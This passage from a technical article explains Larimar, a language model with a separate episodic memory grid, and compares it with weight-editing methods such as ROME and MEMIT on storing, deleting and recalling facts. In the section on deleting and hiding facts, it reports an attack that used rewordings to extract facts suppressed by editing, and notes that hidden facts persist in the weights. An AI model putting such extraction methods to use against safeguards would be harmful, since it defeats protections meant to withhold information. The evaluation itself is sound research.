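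The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how much two of these errors count. (The formula in the 2024 paper gives $L_{\text{text}}$ the opposite sign from the rest, which would reward the decoder for predicting text badly and is presumably a slip.)

Das and colleagues left out $L_{\text{spread}}$ when they trained the GPT-J version they report, and in their comparisons the models trained without it recorded new facts more reliably. Spens and Burgess's simulated hippocampus replays its memories by generating examples from random input. Larimar's generating operation could in principle have supplied its decoder with replayed facts in the same way, but Das and colleagues describe the operation without using it for replay.

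The gradient updates end when this training does. Storing facts later changes only the grid, as in the Kanerva Machine. However, every new decoder needs a round of training before it can use the grid. Retraining the encoder would change its codes, so the user would have to store every fact again. This is the index maintenance problem that Kumaran and colleagues raised for the hippocampus.

### Writing and reading by least squares

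The calculations come from Pham, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Pseudo-Inverse Memory*, who used them to store images. To write a group of facts, Larimar puts their codes into a table $Z$ with one row per fact, and computes

$$W_0 = Z M_0^{\dagger}, \qquad M = W_0^{\dagger} Z$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which extends division to grids of numbers. For a number $x$ other than zero, it is $1/x$. For a grid $W$, the product $W^{\dagger}Z$ is the grid $M$ that brings $WM$ closest to $Z$, measured by the sum of the squared differences. If several grids do equally well, $W^{\dagger}Z$ is the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares. Pham and colleagues wanted that one because it should contain the least redundant information.

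The calculation on the left gives each fact an address, a list of 512 weights that mix the rows of $M_0$ into the closest available match to the fact's code. The match is only approximate, because mixtures of 512 rows can't reproduce every list of 768 numbers. The calculation on the right then finds a new grid, $M$, whose rows reproduce the codes when mixed in the same proportions. Larimar's memory is distributed because an address normally involves most of the rows, so each fact affects most of the grid and each row holds some information about many facts.

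The Kanerva Machine's Bayesian rule keeps the new grid close to the starting one. Pham and colleagues dropped this constraint because they feared that blurry information in the starting grid would spoil the read-outs. They used plain least squares, which ignores the starting value, so the row that settled at 2 in the earlier example would settle at 3, the average of the two codes it received.

An exact pseudoinverse takes a long time to compute for large grids, so Pham and colleagues approximated it with a rule that improves a guess step by step. To invert the number 4, for example, the rule replaces a guess $x$ with $2x - 4x^2$. Starting from 0.1, the guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, close to the exact answer, 0.25. They used seven steps for their grids.

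To read, Larimar works out an address for the question from its code $z_q$ and mixes the rows accordingly:

$$w = z_q M^{\dagger}, \qquad z_{\text{read}} = w M$$

The read-out is the mixture of the grid's rows that comes closest to the question's code. Suppose codes had only three numbers and the grid held a single fact with the code (1, 1, 0). A question with the code (1, 0, 0) would return (0.5, 0.5, 0). This recovers the missing second number at half strength, a simple form of pattern completion. If the grid also held a fact with the code (1, 0, 1), the same question would return (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), a blend of the two facts. If the grid held three independent codes, some mixture of them would match any question exactly, so the read-out would be the question's own code and the memory would add nothing.

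Larimar's codes have 768 numbers and the grid has only 512 rows, so the grid cannot return every possible code intact. Once the grid is full, a randomly chosen code would keep about two thirds of its squared length when read back. Reading this way works poorly when there are many facts.

For the tests with many facts, Das and colleagues therefore calculated the address from the prompt alone ("The meeting is on") and stored the code of the full sentence under it. Entering the same prompt later produces the same address, which retrieves the sentence's code. The address serves as the key and the sentence's code as the value, as in attention. They also left out the random noise that training adds to the codes and addresses, so the same input always gave the same result.

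### Adding and deleting one fact at a time

Facts arrive one at a time, and recomputing the whole grid for each would require storing every old code. Larimar avoids this with a second grid, $C$, of 512 by 512 numbers, which records how strongly past addresses have used each pair of rows together.

The least-squares grid $M$ has to satisfy $CM = W^{\top}Z$, where $W$ holds all the addresses, $Z$ holds all the codes, $W^{\top}$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $C = W^{\top}W$. A new fact with address $w$ and code $z$ adds $w^{\top}w$ to the left-hand grid and $w^{\top}z$ to the right-hand side. Solving for the new $M$ gives

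$$C_{\text{new}} = C + s\,w^{\top}w$$

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + s\,C_{\text{new}}^{-1}\,w^{\top}(z - wM)$$

with $s = 1$. The bracket is the difference between the new code and what the grid currently returns at that address. The rest of the formula spreads the correction over the rows so that the total squared error across all facts, old and new, is as small as possible. Rows that earlier facts have used heavily change less. This is the same kind of correction that the Kanerva Machine makes, with the inverse of $C$ in place of the uncertainty.

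Setting $s = -1$ reverses the update and takes a fact out of the sum.

Suppose a memory with two rows and one column holds the value 1 under the address (1, 0) and the value 0 under the address (0, 1). Then $M = (1, 0)$, both read-outs are exact, and $C$ is the identity matrix.

Now someone writes the value 0 under the address (1, 1). The grid currently returns 1 + 0 = 1 there, so the error is −1. $C$ becomes

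$$C_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correction is −1/3 for each row, and $M$ becomes (2/3, −1/3). Deleting the item restores $C$ and adds 1/3 to each row, which returns $M$ to exactly (1, 0).

| Address | Value written | Read-out with all three items | Read-out after deleting the item at (1, 1) |
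|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

With all three items in the grid, every read-out is wrong by 1/3, including those for the two items that were exact before. No other pair of numbers in the grid would give a lower total error, because the address (1, 1) is the sum of the other two addresses, so its read-out must be the sum of theirs. A new value of 1 would have fitted without changing the grid.

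### How much the grid can hold

A store like this can exactly return any set of values as long as no address is a weighted sum of the others. Addresses with 512 numbers allow at most 512 such facts, and a plain list of 512 separate codes with 768 numbers each would take the same space. The distributed store saves space only when it holds more facts than it has rows, and it then returns some values with errors.

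Beyond its limit, though, errors spread over the stored items and grow gradually, whereas Hopfield's network collapses. Das and colleagues saw this gradual decline in their tests. Pham and colleagues went much further and wrote 8,070 images of handwritten characters into a grid of 32 rows and 100 columns. When they tried to restore the images from noisy versions, about 12 percent of the pixels were wrong on average. The encoder and decoder had trained for a long time on similar characters, so much of what they restored probably came from general knowledge of how characters look.

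The number of rows limits how many facts the grid holds, but the calculation does not make facts fade with time. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, reports a similar result for a small network that kept 32 new pairings in fixed-size grids while filler stretched the text to 1,798 tokens.

Similar addresses cause retrieval errors well before the grid is full. Suppose the two-row memory stores the value 1 at address (1, 0) and the value 0 at address (1, 0.1). The exact solution is $M = (1, -10)$. A question worded slightly differently might have the address (1, −0.05), and the memory would return 1.5 instead of 1. The closer two addresses are, the larger the entries of $M$ must be to separate them, and the more a small change in wording changes the result. Larimar's basic design has no equivalent of pattern separation to prevent this.

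### What deletion does

In the example, deleting the item left the grid exactly as it would have been if the item had never been written. By contrast, there is no simple way to remove the effect of one training example from a network's weights after gradient updates.

However, deletion requires the original code as well as the address. Deleting the item at (1, 1) with a value of 1 instead of 0 would change the grid to (0, −1), and both remaining items would read out wrong. To remove a fact, a user must therefore still have its text or be able to reproduce it word for word.

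Another problem appears when the grid still has room. Suppose it holds only the first two items, and someone deletes the value 1 at the address (1, 0). The grid already returns 1 there, so the error in the bracket is zero. $C_{\text{new}}$ has no inverse in this case, and using a pseudoinverse instead leaves $M$ at (1, 0). Deletion has removed the requirement that the grid return 1 at this address, but the remaining item doesn't use that row, so the old value is still there.

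After the deletion, writing 0 to the same address gives $M = (0, 0)$. If the user had written 0 without first deleting the 1, the count in $C$ would still have included the old item, and the grid would have returned 0.5, the average of the two. Correcting a fact therefore takes two steps. In their forgetting tests, Das and colleagues deleted the fact and then wrote the same prompt with the answer "unknown".

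### Finding an old entry again

To delete a fact, Larimar has to recompute the address it used to store it. This would fail if the address depended on the current state of the grid, as it does in Pham and colleagues' method. Suppose the grid held a single number, 2. A fact with the code 4 would get the address 2, because 2 × 2 = 4. If later writes changed the number to 1, the same fact would get the address 4, and deleting it there would damage the memory without removing the fact.

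Das and colleagues therefore calculate all addresses from another grid, the reference memory, which stays fixed while facts come and go:

$$w = z\,(M^{\text{ref}})^{\dagger}$$

The same prompt now always leads to the same address. The contents of the reference memory matter little if users repeat the stored prompts exactly, and Das and colleagues filled it with random numbers in the forgetting tests. The contents matter more when users rephrase the question. For a test with 1,000 facts and many rewordings, they used 1,000 rows, each containing the code of one prompt for a different fact. The code of a reworded question should then be close to the row for its fact. This assumes that somebody knows the facts in advance or adds a row for each as it arrives.

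Larimar also computes addresses differently in this test. Instead of the pseudoinverse, it uses weights that fall steeply with the distance between the question's code and each row of the reference memory. A row only one percent farther away than the nearest gets about a 23,000th of the nearest row's weight. Nearly all the weight goes to one row, so facts hardly overlap, and only different wordings of the same fact end up in the same place. This is the closest Larimar comes to pattern separation. These weights worked better than the pseudoinverse when there were few wordings of each fact, and worse when there were many.

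It also turns the store into something close to a list of separate records. In *Needle in the Haystack for Memory Based Large Language Models*, Nelson, Kollias and colleagues (2024) made it fully a list when they used Larimar to read long documents. They calculated each sentence's address from its first four words and gave each sentence its own row. The grid then holds the sentences' codes one per row, no longer superimposed, and grows with the length of the document. They kept it in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics processor, so the growth was easy to accommodate.

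### Order and detail

The least-squares solution is the same whatever order the facts arrive in. This is convenient for a list of unrelated facts, but it means the grid doesn't record when anything happened. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (Das, Ko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a story in which John is in the bathroom and later goes to the garden. When asked where John is, Larimar has no way to favor the later sentence.

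Their extended system, MemReasoner, passes the codes through a small recurrent network before storing them, so each code also carries its position in the sequence. It can also read from memory several times, adding each read-out to the question before the next read, as the 2014 memory network did. They warn that pseudoinverses can become numerically unstable when a grid has many more rows than columns, or the reverse.

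"Episodic" is therefore a loose term for Larimar's store, which holds something closer to isolated statements than memories of events. The term fits better under McClelland and colleagues' account, in which the hippocampus also holds new facts.

Each read-out must also represent a whole sentence in 768 numbers. Das and colleagues call the restriction to short facts an obvious limitation of the design. Nelson and colleagues found that Larimar always recovered a hidden three-digit number but only half of the eight-digit ones, even though finding the correct memory row was easy in that test.

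For longer texts, Das and colleagues gave each section its own grid. Larimar reads from every grid, writes the read-outs into a new one, and repeats this until few enough read-outs are left for a single read. The decoder still receives only one vector. Members of the same group later wrote in *EpMAN* (Chaudhury, Das and colleagues, 2025) that Larimar is unsuitable when the relevant information is scattered across a text. EpMAN stores passages separately and lets the decoder attend to several at once.

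### The scope detector

In the table above, the grid returned 1 at the address (1, 1) after deletion, although it no longer held anything there, because a least-squares memory returns a value for every address. If Larimar passed every read-out to the decoder, a stored fact about a meeting would also influence answers about football or chemistry. Das and colleagues therefore added an optional scope detector, which passes the read-out to the decoder only when the question concerns a stored fact. Otherwise, the decoder answers from its weights alone.

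Larimar's detector has two versions. The external one uses MiniLM, a small network trained on 1.1 billion pairs of sentences to give similar codes to sentences with similar meanings. Whenever Larimar stores a fact, the detector keeps its own 384-number code for it. When a question arrives, the detector splits it into sentences, finds the stored code most similar to any of them, and uses that similarity as its score. On 3,800 test sentences, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly accepted 2.9 percent of unrelated sentences and wrongly rejected the same percentage of related ones.

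The internal detector is a classifier that Das and colleagues trained on the codes from Larimar's own encoder, with rewordings of a fact as positive examples and statements about similar subjects as negative ones. The examples came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements that they also used to test Larimar. The detector therefore learns from examples of the kind of fact it will have to recognise, although Larimar's main training never includes the stored facts. The internal detector was worse than the external one at rejecting questions about similar subjects.

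The GPT-J version answered 80 percent of the questions about similar subjects correctly with the detector, but only about 14 percent without it. Storing a fact in a fixed grid is therefore only part of the problem. Keeping that fact out of unrelated answers depends on the detector, which works quite differently from the grid.

The external detector is a separate-record store, with one entry per fact, searched by similarity. At 512 facts its codes take up 196,608 numbers, exactly half as many as the grid, and unlike the grid it grows with each new fact. Each code is also a record of what someone stored, and it remains in the detector after the fact is deleted from the grid, so a user who wants every trace of the fact gone has to delete the code too.

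## How Larimar compared with editing the model's weights

When Das and colleagues published Larimar, the usual way to correct a fact in a trained model was to change its weights. Changing weights quickly risks catastrophic interference, so comparisons between Larimar and weight-editing methods are also relevant to complementary learning systems theory.

### The methods Larimar competed with

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new fact until the model gives the new answer. A constrained version limits how far each weight can move.

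ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, finds where the model recalls a fact and changes only the weights there. To find the place, the researchers garble the model's representation of the subject, such as a car's name, so that the model no longer gives the right maker. They then restore the original activity at one point in the network at a time and note where this brings the answer back. The search usually leads to a middle layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own.

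Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, describe the editing step. In the feed-forward network, a grid of weights $W$ turns an input pattern $k$, which here stands for the subject, into an output $v = Wk$. The editor adds an adjustable list of numbers $\delta$ to this output and uses gradients to find the $\delta$ that makes the model predict the new answer, while all the weights stay fixed. It then changes $W$ so that the network produces $v + \delta$ without help. The smallest change that does this is

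$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\, k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

ROME uses a weighted version of this formula that favours changes with little effect on common inputs. Some effect on other inputs remains, because any pattern $k'$ that overlaps with $k$ also gets part of the change:

$$\Delta W\, k' = \frac{k^{\top}k'}{k^{\top}k}\,\delta$$

If $k$ is (1, 0), the output for (0, 1) stays the same because the two patterns don't overlap, while the output for (0.6, 0.8) moves by 60 percent of $\delta$. French found the same dependence on overlap in networks with eight hidden units.

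MEMIT, from the same group, writes many facts in one calculation and spreads the changes over several layers. Larimar uses closely related mathematics, and Das and colleagues cite the MEMIT paper for the result that their update keeps the grid at the least-squares solution. But MEMIT changes weights that already hold what the model learned in training, while Larimar's grid holds only the added facts. Das and colleagues also point out that other researchers had challenged the idea that a model keeps each fact in one particular place.

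A further weight editor, MEND, trains a separate network in advance to turn the gradient for a new fact into a better-behaved weight change.

SERAC and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC keeps the edits in a cache, and a classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of one of them. If it does, a second model answers using the edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE adds a growing list of keys and values at one layer of the model, as Kollias, Das and Chaudhury (2024) explain in *Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination*. The key is the activity that enters the layer when the model processes the question. The value replaces the layer's normal output, and GRACE learns it by training until the model gives the right answer. Later, if the activity is close enough to a stored key, GRACE swaps in the value. Both methods store edits as separate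 records, though GRACE needs some training for each fact.

A user can also put the new fact in the prompt. IKE, a 2023 method, does this and adds as many as 32 worked examples that show the model when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it.

### Two tests and three measures

CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements, so researchers can check that a model learned a statement from the edit rather than from its training. Suppose the false statement is that Honda created the Nissan Skyline. The edit succeeds if the model, given the original prompt, then assigns a higher probability to "Honda" than to "Nissan". The paraphrase score applies the same test to a reworded prompt. The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects that the edit should not affect, so for another Nissan car the model should still assign a higher probability to "Nissan".

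These tests compare two answers, so a model can pass even if it would have written neither. ZsRE, a set of questions that Omer Levy and colleagues built in 2017 for reading comprehension research, is stricter because the right answer has to be the model's first choice.

Das and colleagues used the first 2,000 CounterFact records and tested each edit separately, so Larimar's memory held one fact at a time. They took most of the scores for the competing methods from earlier papers. Both language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), were already old.

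| Method on GPT-J (CounterFact, percent) | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| New fact in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE with 32 examples | 100.0 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Larimar | 99.6 | 88.4 | 80.4 |
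| Larimar with two stored rewordings | 99.8 | 93.6 | 79.2 |

Fine-tuning on a single fact badly damaged neighbouring facts, much as training only on the penguin damaged what Rumelhart's network knew about other birds. Limiting how far the weights could change protected the neighbouring facts, but the model then often failed to apply the new fact to a reworded prompt. ROME avoided most of this trade-off, so one well-placed change to the weights of a slow learner need not cause catastrophic interference, at least when no other edits are made.

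Larimar did slightly better than ROME on neighbouring facts but clearly worse on rewordings, where it failed about 12 percent of the time compared with ROME's 1 percent. Part of the gap comes from the scope detector, which evidently rejects some rewordings it should accept. Without the detector, Larimar scored 93.6 on rewordings with only one wording stored, but its score on neighbouring facts collapsed. Storing one or two extra wordings of the fact closed about half the gap with ROME, even though the test wording was never one of those stored. But someone has to supply the extra wordings, whereas ROME needed only one wording in total.

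The smaller version of Larimar compared similarly with ROME, scoring 100, 83.5 and 74.7 on the three measures against ROME's 100, 96.4 and 75.4. This comparison is rougher because ROME's scores are for GPT-2 XL, which has about twice as many weights as the GPT-2 large in Larimar.

On ZsRE with GPT-J, Larimar scored lower than ROME on all three measures: success (94.5 against 99.8), paraphrases (70.4 against 95.9) and neighbouring facts (25.1 against 27.2). Storing two rewordings raised Larimar's paraphrase score to 82.2. Both methods' neighbourhood scores were low because the unedited model answered only 27 percent of those questions correctly.

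This kind of test overstates how well editing methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested single edits under both the usual evaluation and one closer to real use. On ZsRE, success was lower under the more realistic evaluation, falling from 96 to 74 percent for ROME, from 95 to 69 percent for MEMIT, and from 100 to 56 percent for fine-tuning. Larimar's scores come from the usual kind of test, so they are probably too high as well.

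Larimar's clearest advantage was speed. These are the times that Das and colleagues measured per edit, averaged over ten edits on one graphics processor:

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.8 seconds | 13.9 seconds |
| GRACE | 13.9 seconds | 19.3 seconds |
| Larimar | 1.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Larimar was 4 to 13 times as fast as ROME and GRACE, because it skips ROME's search and GRACE's training. In earlier timings that Das and colleagues quote, MEND was the fastest method, but it must first be trained on examples of edits. Larimar also needs one-time training, which for the GPT-J version took ten passes through the training text on eight graphics processors.

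### What a thousand edits do to a model

People who maintain a model need to correct many facts over months or years, so the effect of accumulated edits matters more than the effect of one. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, in 20 rounds of 100. For about ten rounds, the edits kept working and the model kept its general language skills. Both then deteriorated quickly and had almost entirely collapsed by the last round.

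To find out why, they used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split each grid of weights into a sum of simple input-output mappings ordered by strength. A grid rebuilt from only the strongest mappings, which made up 5 percent of the total strength, recovered about 63 percent of the model's original performance on language tests. Random changes to the strong mappings did much more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones. The strong mappings gradually rotated as the edits accumulated, and by round 20 they were almost at right angles to their original directions.

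Complementary learning systems theory would predict something like this. The strong mappings hold most of the general structure the slow learner has acquired, and each quick edit changes them slightly to fit one fact. The match is loose, though, because the theory doesn't specify where the damage should occur or how many edits a model can tolerate.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that reads from or writes to the strongest mappings and applies the rest. With this filter, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83 percent on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, and some runs reached 20,000. REVIVE creates a form of separation inside the slow learner by putting the facts into the part of the weights that the general structure uses least. This weakens the argument that a fast store must sit outside the network, because with enough protection the network can take in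 thousands of quick changes.

Editing can also cause damage that is harder to see. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to each of two models with about seven billion weights, using several editors. Three of the five combinations of model and editor fell to about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. One of the three was AlphaEdit on the model Qwen2.5, although AlphaEdit constrains its changes to protect unrelated knowledge. All three still scored 100 percent on edit success, and their neighbouring facts looked normal.

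Even models that kept their exam scores got worse at judging when to use a passage they were given. Anand showed a model passages that contradicted facts it had learned and no edit had changed, and measured whether it relied on the passage or its own memory. Before editing, the model's confidence was a fair guide to whether its choice was right. After 1,000 edits, the error rate among its most confident quarter of choices had risen from 22 to 34 percent. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. In a deliberately hard test that required answers from retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading, MEMIT's edits cut accuracy from 59 to 45 percent.

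This matters for systems that pair a model with a separate store of documents, because a weight edit can make the model worse at using them. The effect on the second model varied threefold depending only on the order of the edits, so Anand's results are stronger evidence that the damage exists than of how large it is. They also differ from those of *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, in which ROME and MEMIT lost general knowledge as edits accumulated but AlphaEdit stayed relatively stable. The two studies used different models, and Anand notes that there seems to be no principle behind which pairings of model and editing method survive.

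Part of the trouble may come from the training order. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), editing by fine-tuning usually means training on one fact until the model has mastered it, then moving to the next. Later facts can then overwrite earlier ones, and the unstable gradients can harm the whole model. The alternative is to cycle through all the new facts in small mixed batches. In the 1995 paper's terms, the first procedure is focused learning and the second is interleaved learning, except that the second mixes the new facts with one another and not necessarily with old knowledge.

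*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories that introduced the new facts, in five successive batches. Recall of earlier batches declined gradually and modestly, and MMLU scores did not fall. Five batches is a short sequence compared with Anand's 1,000 edits, but the result fits the theory's claim that a slow learner can take in new material if it gets enough context and practice.

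### Larimar with many facts

Larimar keeps new facts out of the decoder's weights, so they can only crowd the grid.

To measure how well each method retained its edits, Das and colleagues took 200 ZsRE questions in five wordings each and wrote all 1,000 to memory one after another. They then asked each question in its original wording and scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The small version of Larimar scored 0.97 and the large one 0.92, while GRACE scored 0.93 and MEND 0.27. In a similar test with repeated facts, SERAC scored 0.31, compared with 0.98 for Larimar and 0.96 for GRACE. On wordings that neither system had stored, Larimar overtook GRACE after about 600 edits.

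The retention test was easy for Larimar's memory grid because Das and colleagues gave it one row for each of the 1,000 edits and built its reference memory from all the prompts in advance.

Larimar had more trouble when it had to store many facts at once. With the usual 512 rows, its success on CounterFact was close to 100 percent for up to 512 facts written together and fell to 82 percent for 1,024. This was better than ROME or MEND, but MEMIT kept its accuracy for far larger batches. Success also fell in smaller grids, to about 80 percent with twice as many facts as rows and about 54 percent with four times as many. When Das and colleagues raised both the rows and the facts above 512, success was only about 94 percent, which they suspect is because Larimar had trained with 512 rows.

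Larimar's memory grid had more trouble with rewordings than with the number of facts. In one test, the small model stored 200 entries, divided in different ways between facts and wordings, and then answered questions in unseen wordings. Using the pseudoinverse for its addresses, it recalled 94 percent with ten wordings for each of 20 facts, but 33 percent with one wording for each of 200 facts. A steeper weighting, which puts nearly everything in one row, raised the 33 percent to 69 percent. The grid worked better when it could average several examples of the same fact, which is closer to the theory's slow learner than to its fast one.

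### Deleting facts, and hiding them

To test deletion, Das and colleagues filled the 512-row grid to capacity or to twice its capacity, then replaced one fact with "unknown". They measured how often the model still recalled the deleted fact and how often it recalled the others. For comparison, they gave Llama 2, a larger model with 13 billion weights, 20 facts in its context and marked half of them as ones to forget.

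| Model and number of facts | CounterFact: deleted fact recalled | CounterFact: others recalled | ZsRE: deleted fact recalled | ZsRE: others recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larimar, small, 512 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 2% | 95% |
| Larimar, small, 1,024 | 2% | 79% | 3% | 52% |
| Larimar, large, 512 | 0% | 99.3% | 3% | 86% |
| Larimar, large, 1,024 | 3% | 71% | 4% | 50% |
| Llama 2 with 20 facts in context | 75% | 77% | 68% | 73% |

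Deletion worked at both loads, but the memory was overcrowded at 1,024 facts. The table helps show what the grid gains by superimposing its items. On CounterFact, the small model recalled about 510 of 512 stored facts and about 810 of 1,024. On the stricter ZsRE, it recalled about 485 and 530. Doubling the load therefore increased the number of facts recalled by about 60 percent on CounterFact and about 10 percent on ZsRE, but made every answer less reliable.

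Das and colleagues also tested whether Larimar could keep a model from revealing something it had learned in training. They chose about 300 facts that GPT-J knew, stored "unknown" as the answer to one prompt for each, and then tried to extract the real answer with four rewordings and five attempts at each. They succeeded 17.6 percent of the time. When ROME or MEMIT instead edited the weights to produce an empty answer, the same attack worked 29 and 49.3 percent of the time, respectively. When Larimar stored the whole batch of facts together, the attack worked 21.5 percent of the time.

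Deleting a fact from Larimar's grid removes it only if GPT-J didn't also learn it in training. If GPT-J did learn it, writing "unknown" to the grid only hides the fact, because the decoder's weights still contain it. Anyone who runs the decoder without the grid, or finds a wording that the scope detector misses, can still retrieve it.

### The long-text test

For the long-text test, Das and colleagues collected facts from CNN's summaries of 2021, 2022 and 2023, chosen to fall outside the models' training data. They tested recall from texts containing 64, 96, 128 or 256 facts. The small version of Larimar recalled 89 percent at 64 facts and 86 percent at 256, while the large one went from 82 to 80 percent. Mistral 7B, which read the whole text in its context, fell from 98 to 42 percent. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights recalled 97 percent at 64 facts and 66 percent at 96, then ran out of memory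 at 128.

The longest text in this test was about 7,400 tokens. Among Larimar's three rivals, Mistral had trained with contexts of up to 8,192 tokens, Llama 2 with 4,096, and GPT-NeoX with 2,048, so the result reflects the limits of older models. When the same group tested a later Mistral model in 2025, it found one hidden sentence in 32,000 tokens between 82 and almost 100 percent of the time, depending on the surrounding text. Larimar's flat curve is still interesting because its decoder received only one vector at every text length.

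### Larimar and the theory, point by point

This table sets each part of the theory beside Larimar's design and its test results.

| In the theory | In Larimar | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| The fast store records an event in one exposure | One calculation writes a fact | 99.6 percent success on GPT-J, in 1.7 seconds |
| A separate slow learner holds general knowledge | A language model with frozen weights | No damage to the model as facts accumulate |
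| Part of an event brings back the whole | A prompt brings back the code of the full sentence | Very reliable for the stored wording, less so for others |
| Sparse, well-separated codes keep events apart | Dense codes spread over the grid | Recall falls when facts outnumber rows |
| The fast store replays events to the slow learner | Nothing | No test |
| The slow learner gradually absorbs them | Nothing | No test |

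The first three rows show the strength of the design, which is that a language model can use facts from a store that learns in one step, with no gradient update after the initial training. The fourth row explains most of the failures in the experiments.

Larimar has no consolidation to move old facts out of its memory grid, so the grid either grows with the number of facts, as in the test with 1,000 rows, or loses them. Multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus keeps detailed memories permanently, fits Larimar better than complementary learning systems theory does. But in multiple trace theory the neocortex still gathers general knowledge from repeated events, and Larimar's decoder does not.

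Larimar arguably needed only a fast learner, because its decoder had already learned from a huge body of text. Han (2026), in *EVAF*, calls Larimar the closest earlier system to the paper's own design, but stresses that Larimar stores facts in a separate matrix instead of writing them into the model.

### What followed

Larimar's published retests seem to come from the group that built it. In the paper on MemReasoner, which adds order and repeated reading to Larimar's grid, Das and colleagues trained both systems on short stories about people moving between six places. Each question required one fact from the story. Larimar answered 63 percent correctly when the story had no irrelevant text, and 14 percent, about what guessing would give, when irrelevant text stretched it to 128,000 tokens. MemReasoner scored 97 and 81 percent on the same two tests. In a task that required following the value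 of a variable, Larimar was right more than 92 percent of the time when the answer took one step, and almost never when it took two.

Repeated reading alone was not enough for the harder questions. On stories that required two facts in the right order, MemReasoner scored 38 percent without filler, slightly below Larimar's 42 percent. It scored 76 percent when trained with the relevant facts marked in 1 percent of the stories, and 100 percent when they were marked in all of them. With 128,000 tokens of text, these last two scores fell to 28 and 51 percent.

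MemReasoner also moved away from superimposed storage. It uses the grid to find the relevant fact, then gives the decoder that fact's own, separately stored code. With long texts, it first keeps only the 125 facts closest to the question and rebuilds the grid from those. Without this step, average accuracy on single-fact questions over texts of 16,000 tokens or more fell from 89 to 63 percent.

Newer editors have mostly been compared with systems other than Larimar. *MEMOIR* (2025), tested on up to 15,000 edits, and *PRISM Edit* (2026) both used GRACE and WISE as their memory-based comparisons. WISE adds a side memory of weights and a router that selects either that memory or the original network. *PRISM Edit*, which changes the model's weights, consistently beat GRACE and WISE on reworded questions. The paper's explanation, which also applies to Larimar, is that a store outside the weights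 depends on how well a new question matches its contents.

A more radical change is to build the model with a place for facts. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, use a design in which the model looks up a learned vector for each short sequence of words it reads, and feeds these vectors into the rest of the network. EngramEdit edits only the vectors. It writes several wordings of the new fact, finds the change in the looked-up signal that makes the model give the new answer, and then divides that change among the vectors that the wordings use. The division minimises

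$$\lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

where $A$ records which wording uses which vector, $B$ holds the changes required, $u_j$ is the change to vector $j$, and $U$ collects all the $u_j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is higher for short or common word sequences, since many unrelated texts use them. For example, suppose that one wording needs a total change of 1 and uses a rare sequence with a penalty of 0.1 and a common one with a penalty of 10. The rare sequence then takes about 0.90 of the change and the common one about 0.01, leaving a small shortfall.

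Cai and colleagues report 99.5 percent success on CounterFact, 97.0 on rewordings and 85.2 on neighbouring facts, where the unedited model scored 86.8. The best rival scored 67.1 on rewordings. On ZsRE, the method did less well on neighbouring facts, scoring 38.3 percent compared with 41.6 before any edits. These numbers are not directly comparable with Larimar's because the models differ. The design stores facts so that editing one seldom affects another, much as pattern separation does in the hippocampus. But each fact still requires its own optimisation, and the edit changes trained parts of the model.

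Larimar's group then went in the opposite direction, towards separate records. Chaudhury and colleagues built EpMAN, which cuts a long text into passages of 256 tokens and stores a code for each passage along with the decoder's complete keys and values. EpMAN scores every passage by its similarity to the question, keeps the best few, and multiplies their values by those scores so that the decoder pays more attention to the more relevant passages. In training, it gives the top five passages random weights between 0.9 and 1, in shuffled order, to teach the decoder to find the answer even when the scoring ranks the right passage low. When answering, it can also include the passages on either side of those it selects.

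On texts of 16,000 to 256,000 tokens with misleading facts inserted, EpMAN with Mistral averaged 77.7 percent on a recall test. Mistral alone averaged 42.6 percent when it read the text directly and 71.7 percent with an ordinary search for relevant passages. On two question-answering tests, EpMAN's lead over ordinary search was about 5 points and about 1 point. Most of the gain over plain Mistral therefore comes from searching separate passages, which simpler systems also do. EpMAN also has to store the full keys and values of the whole text, and Chaudhury and colleagues name the memory this takes as a main limitation.

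## Keeping episodes as separate records and reading them into the context

Most memory systems built for language models since 2024 work much like EpMAN but are usually simpler. They save each event or passage as its own record, search the records when a question arrives, and add the text of the best matches to the context. The model's weights stay frozen. This can only work if the model can learn from text it has just read.

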